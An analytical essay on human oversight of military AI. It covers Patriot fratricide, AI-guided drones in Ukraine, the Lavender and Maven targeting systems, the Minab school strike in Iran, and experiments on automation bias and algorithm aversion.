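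Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) adds that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot misclassified targets. The Army neither fully fixed the fault nor taught operators about it. Training consisted largely of routine drills, and the culture was to react quickly and trust the system "without question". This encouraged automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing also found that officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

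Hawley's findings complicate the Board's recommendation to give operators more control. He argues that if a crew has too little training, an automated system is fully automatic in practice, whatever the rules require. People are also bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. The general who asked him to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications but didn't lengthen their training much, and Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

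He doesn't want to abolish the automatic mode, because a crew that faces many ballistic missiles at once can't approve each shot. The Air Force went too far the other way after the second incident, when it prohibited Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the order effectively removed Patriot from the war, though by luck no more ballistic missiles came.

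The Vincennes crew ignored correct data, and the Patriot crews trusted a wrong classification. Neither case is evidence that people, or machines, should always make the decision. In both cases the fatal errors were misidentifications of the target, and people could have made them less likely beforehand. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents, likewise traces both cases to flaws in how the armed forces buy systems and develop software.

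### Drones that lose their pilots

In Ukraine, radio jamming gives armed forces a reason to automate that has little to do with reaction time. The pilot of a small attack drone steers it through a camera, and the enemy can drown out the radio link with noise. Engineers therefore add *terminal guidance*. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and a computer on the drone finds the same shape in each new picture and steers towards it, even if the link fails.

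Axe (2026) reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that in 2025 small quadcopters became the first drones to get AI targeting on a large scale. In spring 2026, Ukrainian units began using larger fixed-wing drones with the same ability against supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front.

Ukraine makes tens of thousands of these fixed-wing drones a year, according to Axe, and its companies were producing 4.5 million small first-person-view drones annually by 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Neither total shows how many have AI guidance. The defence publisher Janes cites a Russian security source as saying that most Ukrainian drones striking inside Russia fly pre-programmed routes by themselves, while some of those sent against high-value targets stay under active control. People still choose where the pre-programmed drones go.

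There is less evidence on how often AI-guided drones hit. More than 30 Ukrainian formations use one guidance module that costs about $50. The highest figure for its effect is four times as many successful strikes as when a pilot steers all the way. If pilots hit with 15 drones out of 100, this best case would mean 60 hits, or about two drones per hit instead of seven. A Ukrainian operator who had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and struggled with vehicles on uneven ground. The convoy attacks of 2026 suggest that it has improved since.

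A drone can avoid jamming without autonomy by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam and which lets the pilot watch until impact. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put the share of drones using such cables at 32 percent for Ukraine and 24 percent for Russia, though the website is a weaker source than the others here. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chair of Ukraine's committee on artificial intelligence, told Euromaidan Press that cables had worked far better than AI targeting. Cables can snag and limit a drone's range, so they are less suitable for reaching a convoy 100 miles away.

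People still choose most of the targets. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, found that human operators kept control over lethal decisions. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded that these systems typically don't find, select and attack targets entirely by themselves. A drone that flies on to the lorry its pilot marked is carrying out the pilot's decision, much as a fire-and-forget missile does.

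The pilot's role is shrinking. In autumn 2026 a Ukrainian soldier told Martyshchenko, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, that the AI can detect a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see, and draw a square around it. At 25 metres per second the drone takes 40 seconds to reach it, which is enough time to look at a clear picture. But a pilot who can't make out the object relies on the software to distinguish a lorry full of soldiers from a farmer's lorry. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

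Designers also decide what a drone does if jamming cuts the link before anyone has marked a target. It can turn back, crash harmlessly or look for a target itself. Only the last option makes the drone an autonomous weapon, and a unit whose drones keep turning back will be tempted to choose it.

### How much time each task leaves

The missile and drone times in this table follow from the speeds and distances assumed above. The captain's time comes from the Vincennes investigation, and the range in the last row comes from American policy on counter-drone equipment.

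| Task | Time | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a missile with Phalanx | 2 to 5 seconds | Nothing useful |
| Launch at a 900 m/s missile and keep a second shot | About 6 seconds | Stop an obvious mistake, at best |
| Launch at a single 300 m/s missile and keep a second shot | About a minute | Check and approve |
| Decide whether an aircraft is hostile | 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | Check its height, code and route |
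| Guide a drone over its last kilometre | About 40 seconds | Watch and break off, if the link works |
| Approve a new weapon | Days to months | Test it, ask for changes or refuse |

Very fast missiles and large salvos therefore leave too little time for a person to decide on each shot. People can still write the rules for those shots, and speed is no reason to use the same automatic setting against aircraft that are minutes away. A planned strike on a building leaves even more time for a person to decide.

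The pressure for speed has nonetheless reached the approval of weapons. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that small drones have repeatedly flown over American bases, and that on 28 September 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as an operational risk. He wants one type of approval for tested systems to take days or weeks instead of months. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a revised memo of 5 November requires officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use such equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force.

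The policy covers approvals and does not change who may fire. Some of the delays it targets, such as waiting for permission to use a radio frequency, do little to make anyone safer. But officials who must report every refusal have a reason to stop refusing, and safety reviews are among the steps Hegseth wants to speed up. Years before Patriot shot down the Tornado, testers found that the system mistook aircraft for missiles, and the Army kept using it without fully correcting the fault.

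## Human approval of targets in Gaza and Iran

In a bombing campaign, an officer normally approves each target before an attack. When software supplies hundreds of targets, the officer is exercising judgment only if they could discover that a target is wrong and would then reject it. The wars in Gaza and Iran offer some evidence of how often officers could do this, and of whether the enemy or the commanders set the pace of the attacks.

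### The names on Lavender's list

The Israeli air force ran out of targets in Gaza during fighting in 2014 and again in 2021, because people were slow to find them. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said the old rate was about 50 targets a year. He said a targeting directorate equipped with AI produced 100 a day in the war of May 2021, and the air force attacked half of them. One of the directorate's programs, the Gospel, recommends buildings as targets, while a program called Lavender recommends people.

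Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers. They spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine, run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, which published their accounts in April 2024. The officers said that at one point Lavender listed as many as 37,000 men it linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military checked a sample, found about 90 percent of the names correct, and approved the list for wide use.

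In earlier wars, officers discussed whether someone was a lawful target, and a legal adviser signed off. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, commanders pressed for more targets. The officer quoted by Hill and Gerras spent about 20 seconds on each target. He said he handled dozens a day and added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

According to +972, officers used those seconds mainly to make sure that the target was a man. That check would miss any man listed by mistake, such as a policeman whose phone calls resembled a militant's or a man who had the same name as one. A reviewer contributes little if he checks only for an error the program rarely makes. For example, if a tenth of the 37,000 names were wrong, and 100 of those 3,700 people were women, the check would remove the 100 women and leave 3,600 men. This is not an estimate of deaths, because the military did not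 attack everyone on the list.

Another officer defended the practice by saying that in wartime nobody has time to investigate every junior militant, so "you're willing to take the margin of error of using artificial intelligence". Whether there was time depends partly on the number of names and officers. Spending ten minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 6,200 hours, or 39 days for twenty officers working eight hours a day. Kohavi said the directorate had hundreds of people.

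Ten minutes may still be far too short for deciding to kill someone, but it is thirty times as long as the officer took, and whether a man belongs to Hamas rarely changes within a month. The military had reasons to hurry. Its intelligence staff had other work during a ground war, and a militant left alive for another month may kill people. But the enemy's speed did not require a 20-second check, and commanders chose to approve more targets rather than spend longer checking each one.

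The people around a target change much faster than his identity does. The officers described another program, called "Where's Daddy?", which followed men on the list until they went home, where the air force could find them easily and where their families also lived. According to +972, the military had decided in advance to accept up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant. This limit works much as the weight *w* does in the targeting formula. Once someone has set it for thousands of cases, the officer who approves a particular strike has little left to decide.

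An after-action report by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because analysts had discarded the cases they examined and rejected. A program trained only on confirmed targets has no examples of buildings that looked suspicious but turned out to be harmless, and those are the examples it most needs. Reviewers could not see this gap on their screens. The institute's vice-president hoped that the military had since corrected the problem.

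The Israeli military denies much of the account. It says it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that the supposed list is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. The two accounts could both be accurate, because what the officers say they did may differ from what the directives require. The agreement among six officers is stronger evidence than one officer's word, but all six were anonymous, and no outsider has inspected the database.

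### From sensor to strike

The American system, Maven, is easier to describe, because the Pentagon and its contractor have demonstrated it in public. Project Maven began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Its main product is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how a target moves through it:

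1. The software puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. In 2024, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources.
2. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst can confirm or correct the label.
3. A user selects a target, and the software ranks the aircraft and other weapons nearby by how soon they could strike, how far away they are and how much fuel they need.
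4. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same screen.

Adding a language model lets people ask questions in ordinary words. The model can also look for patterns in thousands of detections and suggest courses of action. Anthropic's Claude has done this job so far, though the company is now in a dispute with the Pentagon over its contract.

A person clicks at every step that matters legally, so Maven is a decision-support system and not an autonomous weapon. Central Command says that people make the final decisions about what to strike.

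In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the project, recalled that before such software his colleagues spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it.

These figures are less reassuring together than separately. If Cukor's percentages applied to the cell in Iraq, its 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 people working on it full time. Even if the 20 people who replaced them did nothing but analysis, they could give each target only a third as much human attention. Cukor was speaking loosely, and the software now does some of the analysis itself, so the real ratio could be quite different. But a military that saves 97 percent of the work and then cuts 99 percent of the staff hasn't used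 the time saved to consider targets more carefully. CSIS nonetheless concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. The exercises measured the cell's output, which supports the claim about speed, but they didn't measure its error rate.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before the system existed. The total passed 13,000 over 38 days. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior officials said Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose the weapons for them.

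A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 in 38 days is one about every four minutes. Officers could have had longer than that for each decision, because many teams work at once and planners compile much of a first-day list before the war. If 100 officers had shared the first thousand targets, each would have had ten and could have spent more than two hours on each target within a single day. So the tempo alone does not show that approval was a formality.

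There were also sound military reasons for a fast start. An attacker who hits air defences, headquarters and missile launchers together gives the defender less chance to hide the launchers or fire them. For those targets, the enemy did impose a deadline. But a list of a thousand targets also contains buildings that have stood for decades, and officers can check these buildings weeks before the first strike.

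Bloomberg reported in September that there was another reason planners had little time for checking. According to its official sources, President Trump asked for an overwhelming air assault in the last days of February, which left planners less time to compile targets.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. By October, Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties, had identified at least 157 people who died, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The local prosecutor's final count is 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Earlier totals were higher. In March, Turse (2026) reported in *Pentagon Report* that at least 175 people had died and that the US military attributed the strike to a "targeting error".

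Human Rights Watch (2026) located the school on the edge of a compound belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite pictures show how someone could have mistaken it for part of the base and how easily they could have corrected the mistake. In 2013 the building stood inside the compound's outer wall. By late 2016 a new wall separated it from the base, and it had its own entrances from outside. By 2017 a football pitch was visible from above. The school also had a colourful website and had been posting online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

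The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so accounts of it come from officials who talked to reporters. In March the New York Times reported the inquiry's preliminary finding that American forces had carried out the strike, probably using outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two people familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that intelligence files had labelled the school a factory or an arms depot. In July CNN reported that users had ignored warnings from intelligence systems that the information about the target was out of date.

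The government has conceded much less in public. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit. In July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the inquiry's findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In November, the Pentagon said it was still investigating.

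A UN fact-finding mission on Iran reached a firmer conclusion in September. Jeyaretnam (2026), in *U.S. May Have Committed War Crimes in Iran, U.N. Report Says*, reports that the mission found the United States had launched "indiscriminate attacks", including the one on the school. The mission thought the attackers had hit the building they meant to hit, so the deaths did not come from a stray missile or an attack on something next door. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attackers knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and recklessly went ahead, which would be a war crime.

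"Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. The mission also lacked the American account of events. According to Shalev, it wrote to Washington three times and received no answer. The Pentagon holds the target file and related messages, the only records that could show who knew what.

There is therefore strong evidence that an American missile hit the school and that the school had been visibly separate from the base for about a decade. The account of the outdated file is plausible and comes from several news organisations, but it depends on unnamed officials. The report that people ignored a warning comes from only one of those organisations.

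### What AI had to do with it

Much less is known about the part AI played. Nobody has published evidence that a chatbot picked the school, though many people inferred it because Maven helped select targets in the campaign and Claude ran inside Maven. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that, according to the available analyses, a chatbot apparently played no decisive part in selecting the target, and points to old data and the process that led to the strike. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg in September did list overreliance on AI among the causes, along with gaps in the information about the site and cuts to the staff who protect civilians, but they did not explain publicly what the AI had done.

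Four months after the strike, Amnesty International USA complained that it still had no further information about any use of AI in the decision. It added that Anthropic's chief executive had said he didn't know whether or how the military had used his company's software to select targets in Iran, and had pointed out that a human makes the final decision. Palantir likewise says that its military customers decide how to use its product, according to MyJoyOnline. Both suppliers have a fair point, but they are relying entirely on human approval whose quality they can't vouch for.

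The public facts fit several different failures. Software may have proposed the building because an old database listed it as military. People may have chosen it years ago, and Maven may have only kept the entry and matched it to a missile. CNN's report suggests a third possibility, that the software flagged the file as out of date and people went ahead anyway. In that case, the software provided better information than the people acted on, and the failure was in the human approval.

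If officers ignored a correct warning from the software, making the software more accurate would not have prevented this strike. A fixed limit on the age of the data, like the one suggested for the targeting formula, probably would have, because users can't ignore it as they can a warning. But it would also have blocked strikes on many valid targets on the eve of a war, and a commander in a hurry would have wanted a way around it. Whether to allow that is a decision to make during training.

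### Belgrade and Kunduz

American forces have made very similar mistakes without such software. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had meant to destroy a Yugoslav arms-procurement office. Its staff knew the office's street address, but they located it on the map with a method too crude for bombing. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still showed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. One intelligence officer raised doubts about the location before the attack, but it went ahead.

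On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized, but the coordinates it had received led its sensors to an open field. It looked nearby for a building that fitted the description and settled on the hospital. About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to its headquarters. The hospital was on the headquarters' list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched.

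Anyone who blames AI for Minab should consider that experienced people, working with maps and radios, have also attacked protected buildings because a file was wrong or because nobody consulted a correct one. Software would probably have helped in Kunduz, because a computer can compare a pair of coordinates with a list of protected sites in far less than a second, and a minute would have been enough time to warn the crew. The same check would not have helped in Belgrade, where the list was wrong.

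However, software that lowers the error rate can still lead to more mistakes if it lets a force strike faster. Suppose people working without software make one such mistake in every 2,000 targets. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will make one every 20 days on average. Now suppose software halves the error rate, to one in 4,000, but lets the force strike 1,000 targets a day. It will make a mistake every four days, so the campaign is more dangerous even though each strike is safer. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the additional strikes achieve.

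### The people who used to check

In 2022 the Pentagon set up a programme to reduce civilian harm. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* puts its staff at 200, about 30 of whom worked at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeting specialist, was a senior adviser there until he lost his job in the spring 2025 cuts. He told ProPublica that the military had finally been getting serious about the problem. Under Pete Hegseth, who made "lethality" a priority, the Pentagon dissolved the mission, and Bryant says it now exists mostly on paper. At Central Command, a team of ten shrank to one, and only a handful of posts were restored during the war.

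Bryant has an interest in saying that his work mattered, but the Army's inspector general also reported that the military no longer had the people or tools to comply with two laws that require it to maintain a civilian-casualty policy and keep the centre running.

If checking a building against recent images and public sources takes two hours, checking a thousand targets takes 2,000 hours. Ten people working ten hours a day would need 20 days, and one person would need 200. The ten would not normally have checked every target themselves, and they might not have reached the school. But a search like the one reporters later did from their desks would have found the school's website.

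This loss differs from the one Hill and Gerras describe, in which machine speed overwhelms the officer who makes the final decision. Before the war started, when no enemy was forcing it to hurry, the Pentagon adopted Maven while cutting the staff whose job was to slow down bad strikes. It could have used the time Maven saved for more checking.

### A false report about a ship

Another case from 2026 ended better, but only narrowly. According to CNN, AI had partly written a false intelligence report about a Chinese ship, and people caught the error when aircraft were already in the air.

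The aircraft's travel time saved the situation. A plane flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 40 minutes to cover 600 kilometres, and in that time someone can ask where a claim came from, find that nothing supports it and call the pilot back. Someone who discovers the same error seconds before a missile hits has no time to stop it. If planners shorten every step between a report and a weapon, they will unknowingly remove some of these accidental chances to catch errors.

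The error was still caught late. An analyst could have found it before the report went out, and whoever sent the aircraft could have asked for the report's sources. The case also shows that AI can mislead a commander without recommending any target. Maven marks its guesses with a yellow box, so the analyst at least knows that a machine made them. A fluent paragraph in an intelligence report looks the same whether a person checked its facts or a language model made them up, so an officer who takes ten careful minutes over the decision may still be reasoning from something false. He needs to know which parts a model wrote and what evidence supports them.

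### What Congress heard

On 16 September 2026 the House of Representatives' Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held a hearing on military AI. The witnesses' main warning was that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Elke Schwarz, who co-wrote the reply to Heller about faith in machines, had similarly told MyJoyOnline that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves very little time to verify that a target isn't civilian.

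The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Nobody appeared for the Pentagon or Palantir, and no witness listed was a serving officer who had approved targets in Iran. The warning is consistent with what the Israeli officers said about Lavender, but the hearing could not establish how American officers had used their time.

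In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what legislators should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. It would be particularly useful to know how many of the software's recommendations officers refused. If a list is 90 percent accurate, a careful reviewer should reject about ten names in every hundred. A reviewer who approves them all isn't catching the errors, even if he has signed each approval. Even when a reviewer rejects ten, someone still has to check whether they were the right ten. Neither the Israeli nor the American military has published the number of refusals for these campaigns.

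## Experiments on people who decide with machine advice

Experimenters know which of the machine's recommendations are wrong, so they can count how many errors people catch and how often people reject good advice. The records from Gaza and Iran don't show either.

### What a check is worth

A human check changes accuracy by

(machine error rate × share of errors caught) − (machine success rate × share of correct advice overruled)

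Suppose a program makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A reviewer who overrules 5 percent of the right ones introduces 45 errors. If he also corrects 30 of the wrong ones, accuracy falls by 1.5 percentage points, and if he corrects 60, it rises by 1.5 points.

A more accurate program is harder for a person to improve on. If the program errs in 2 percent of 1,000 cases, the person has 20 mistakes to catch among 980 correct recommendations. If they still overrule 5 percent of the correct ones, they add 49 errors, so accuracy falls even if they catch all 20 mistakes.

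But accuracy gives wrongful strikes and missed targets equal weight. A reviewer who prevents 30 wrongful strikes but causes 45 missed targets is still worth keeping for anyone who thinks a wrongful strike is more than one and a half times as bad as a missed target. The formula also leaves out that an officer can often look again tomorrow at a target he refused today.

Automation bias lowers the share of errors that people catch. *Algorithm aversion*, the opposite tendency to reject a program's advice despite evidence that it is reliable, raises the share of good advice that people overrule. An experiment must measure both shares to show whether a check helps.

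### Choosing a missile

Mary Cummings, then an engineer at MIT, studied automation bias while the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that people could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, and someone would have to decide quickly which one to send to a target that had just appeared. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether the computer should recommend a missile.

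Seventy engineering undergraduates trained for about an hour and a half, and the 64 who passed a quiz stayed in the experiment. Each student studied a printed table of missiles and targets and circled the missile they judged best, once with a program's help and once without. The program marked its top three choices with symbols showing their rank. Half of the students received intelligence that the program couldn't take into account, which made its first choice wrong.

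Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, whether or not it was correct. Overall, the ranking made no significant difference to their accuracy. But they made more mistakes when it was wrong than when it was right, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2.4 percent of the time. Cummings and Guerlain acknowledge that this doesn't prove the ranking caused the mistakes. The students with the wrong ranking also had an extra piece of intelligence to consider, so their problem may have been harder.

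For the next prototype, Cummings and Guerlain kept the part of the automation that removed unsuitable missiles, such as those with too little fuel or the wrong warhead, and dropped the ranking of the rest. The computer would do the tedious search, and a person would weigh the remaining options. This change gave up the speed that the ranking had gained. They also cite an experiment on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Compared with pilots who had no computer advice, those with correct advice did better and those with wrong advice did worse.

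Cummings also helped to test what people do when time runs short. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, gave 16 people, mostly MIT students, five minutes to match missiles with missions. They could work by hand or call on an algorithm. In one version, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the priorities, which left 90 seconds to plan again. This doubled the odds that people would call on the algorithm. (Doubling the odds turns an even chance into two chances in three.)

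That fits Hill and Gerras's prediction that people under pressure will rely on the machine. Participants' performance didn't change significantly, though an experiment with 16 people could easily miss a real change. Several said afterwards that they should have used the algorithm but were too stressed to. The best performer under pressure accepted the algorithm's plan as good enough, then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles.

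### Ten seconds to identify an aircraft

The largest experiment on the subject used a much simpler task. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, to decide whether pictures showed a friendly or an enemy aircraft. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten more with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of these rounds, after answering, they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

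People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the rate depended on how much people knew about AI and how often they used it. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least AI background changed 20 percent of their answers. The rate peaked at 25 percent among those with somewhat more and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Their explanation is that novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experienced people have learned its limits.

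Changing an answer does help when the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Horowitz and Kahn found that, among people who had done badly during practice, those with little background in AI changed their answers for the better only about half the time, so they gained nothing from the advice. For those with the most background, nearly 70 percent of changes were for the better.

It is hard to call the rest of the switching a bias. On average, people got only 53 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested. Half of the advice was wrong, because the experimenters chose at random whether it would be correct, but participants had no way of knowing this. The design also can't isolate the effect of time pressure, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft.

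In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had gone to university and were 25 or younger. The cadets changed 14 percent of their answers after advice, and the civilians changed 23 percent. Half of the advice was wrong, so it contradicted a participant's first answer about half the time, regardless of the participant's skill. If people changed their answers only when the advice contradicted them, the civilians did so in nearly half of those cases and the cadets in just over a quarter.

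Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust in AI was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may be the reason. More cadets rejected than accepted the statement that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians clearly leaned toward accepting it. But the cadets also got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, against 52 percent for the civilians. People who can recognise the aircraft need less advice, so some of the difference may come from skill at the task. The surveys were also three years apart, and Kahn and colleagues say they can't prove that training caused the difference. West Point could check this by teaching a randomly chosen half of a class about automation bias and then testing everyone.

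### Approving a strike

Three publications from 2026 come closer to the decision to bomb a building than aircraft-identification tests do, but they appear to describe a single experiment and should count as one piece of evidence. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a close replica of an AI system for military targeting. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if many civilians might be harmed. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) calls this strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

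The result counts against the assumption that people will approve whatever a computer recommends, at least when they can see what is at stake. But it doesn't show that they trusted the software the right amount. Suppose people approve 80 percent of the strikes that human officers recommend and 70 percent of those that software recommends, but only half of each set are justified. They trust the software less than they trust the officers, but still far too much.

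The experiment is also hard to reconcile with the account of an Israeli officer who said he spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such hurried checks were probably wrong, and attribute Lavender's errors to the level of confidence that commanders chose to accept. If the reports were right, the setting may explain the difference, since a volunteer in an experiment has no commander demanding more targets.

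### Officers against planning software

The US Air Force tested machine advice on more realistic work in 2025, in three Las Vegas trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each trial, software companies and the Air Force's own programmers had about two weeks to build tools for military staff who direct air battles.

| Trial | Staff working without AI | With AI tools, or by the tools |
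|---|---|---|
| DASH 1 | Baseline | Seven times as fast, three times as many valid solutions |
| DASH 2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, some of them unworkable |
| DASH 3 | About 19 minutes, 48 percent of plans viable | Under a minute, 97 percent viable for the best tool |

Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports that in the first trial, machines made errors about as often as people. The same American and Canadian staff went through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

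The second trial produced mistakes that a hurried reviewer could easily miss. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a plan to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Major General Robert Claude, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), concluded that a person would have to check the plans "for the foreseeable future".

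The number of plans makes that difficult. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to Henley's official report, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. In one case, 70 percent of a tool's recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised that above 90 percent. If 30 percent of 6,000 solutions were invalid, a person checking one solution a minute would need 100 hours to find all 1,800 bad ones. A commander needs only one good plan for each problem, so nobody has to read them all, but then the software's ranking determines which plans a person considers.

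*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports figures for the third trial that seem to show AI tools far outperforming people. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them unfamiliar problems, including some in electronic warfare and at sea. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, and people under pressure forgot material that the software retained. The company behind the best tool had also reworked all the data beforehand so that its program could read them. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

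These caveats don't make the result irrelevant, because wars also bring unfamiliar problems and stressed staff. But the simulation couldn't fully represent the weather, so people added its effects by hand. The 97 percent figure is therefore weak evidence that the tools had stopped making mistakes like the one with the infrared weapons.

A human check on software this accurate could easily do harm. Even a reviewer who caught all of the bad plans, which made up 3 percent of the total, would lower accuracy if he rejected more than about 3 percent of the good ones. The published results don't show whether real officers would do this, because they count valid plans without separating the bad plans officers caught from the good ones they rejected. The trials are much better evidence that software can plan quickly than that people can or can't supervise it.

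The Air Force has since begun to connect the tools. In May 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management*, one program identified objects, a second matched them with weapons and a third wrote plans. One captain said his team used to complete one task in 50 minutes to an hour and could now do five or six in that time. Ohlund was still waiting for the full analysis. If each of three programs is right 97 percent of the time and none corrects another's mistakes, the final plan is right 91 percent of the time. At 90 percent each, the plan is right only 73 percent of the time, and an officer who sees only the final plan has to look for errors from all three steps.

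### What helps, and what it costs

Explanations have the most direct experimental support. According to the abstract on Schneier on Security, they lead to more thoughtful evaluation and less algorithm aversion. But greater willingness to approve strikes is an improvement only if the extra approvals are mostly correct. A persuasive explanation of a wrong recommendation could make people catch fewer errors. Explanations also take time to read. If one adds 12 seconds to an 18-second check, five officers can review 600 targets an hour instead of 1,000.

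Training happens before a battle, so it takes no time during one. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards for the people who use these systems. It also compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that display design can contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots, so training won't make up for every poorly designed display.

A different remedy is to give people fewer cases. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. People also made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction.

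Suppose the program that makes 1,000 recommendations and 100 errors has high confidence in 800 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and low confidence in the other 200, 80 of them wrong. If a reviewer who catches 30 percent of errors and overrules 5 percent of good advice reviews everything, he catches 30 errors but overrules 45 good recommendations, a net loss of 15. If he reviews only the low-confidence cases, he catches 24 errors and overrules 6 good recommendations, a net gain of 18. He also has five times as long for each case.

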